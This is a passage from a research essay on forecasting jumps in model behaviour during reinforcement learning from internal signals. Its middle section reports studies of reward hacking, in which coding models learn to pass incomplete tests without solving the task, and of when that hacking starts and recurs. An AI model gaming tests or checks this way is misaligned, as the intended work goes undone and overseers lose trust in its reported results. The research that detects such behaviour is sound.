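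In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small models to play tic-tac-toe and examined them every 300 steps. Training made some information, such as how far the game had progressed, more prominent inside the models without adding new concepts. The models gradually chose better moves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also tracks internal features during training and describes how easy and hard problems strengthen different ones, but it makes no forecasts.

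No published study appears to have forecast a jump in reasoning from an internal precursor measured during a reinforcement learning run.

### A precursor of reward hacking

The closest study concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train coding models with incomplete tests that some wrong programs could pass. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of such programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why.

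The share of programs for which the model's answers scored highly on all three questions passed 35% at about step 124. Hacking became frequent 40 steps later, at about step 164. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current rate of hacking showed. At checkpoints where hacks were still below 5% of answers but the score was high, the hacking rate 20 steps later averaged 37%.

Related signals in the model's internal activity appeared even earlier, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. But Beigi and colleagues defined these signals using the model at step 200, when hacking was already common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints, so an observer at step 96 could not have computed them. The questions put to the model did not depend on a later checkpoint, though the 35% threshold was descriptive and not fixed in advance for a blind test.

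At about step 180, the team switched one copy of the model to an accurate reward. Hacking fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but the score from the questions stayed at about 0.73, so the high score was a false alarm while the accurate reward was in place. When the team restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, hacking became frequent again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score apparently measured the model's ability to hack, and the reward determined whether it used that ability.

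One run is also a poor guide to when the next will change. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the start of detectable hacking varied substantially between repeated runs and that the initial rate of hacking did not determine it. They therefore used several smaller runs to predict a range of likely starting steps.

### Applying the method to a reasoning jump

Ordinary training logs are a weak substitute for an internal signal. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models can forecast training runs from their logs. Every model trained for this task did worse at forecasting reinforcement learning rewards than a baseline that repeated the last recorded value.

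To forecast a jump like DELTA's from a model's internals, researchers would first need to know which internal feature precedes it. Earlier research had identified such a precursor for induction. In the DELTA puzzles, a candidate might be an internal record of how much of the colour pattern has appeared so far, but nobody has reported looking for it.

Training would also have to build the precursor during the plateau. In next-token prediction, every token provides a training signal, yet the previous-token head didn't form in Howe's original language when there were no repeated passages to make it useful. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a group of answers that all fail provides no training signal. An internal precursor might therefore start to form only once some answers succeed, and by then the log of correct answers would already give some warning.

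Partial credit or easier problems could make the precursor form sooner, but they could cause false alarms like those in the altered language. A component might form because it earns partial credit, even if the model never combines it with the others into a full solution. Requiring both the internal signal and a few complete solutions before raising an alarm would reduce this risk but probably shorten the lead time.

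Blocked runs would be easier to arrange. DELTA already includes two kinds, the HAS run that kept partial credit and the one that followed practice on COMPR. The number of runs is the greater obstacle. Howe used a single consumer graphics card, whereas 1,000 steps of DELTA took about 1,150 GPU-hours. Repeating Howe's 30 successful and 15 blocked runs at that scale would take about 52,000 GPU-hours, about half as many as the longest ScaleRL run.
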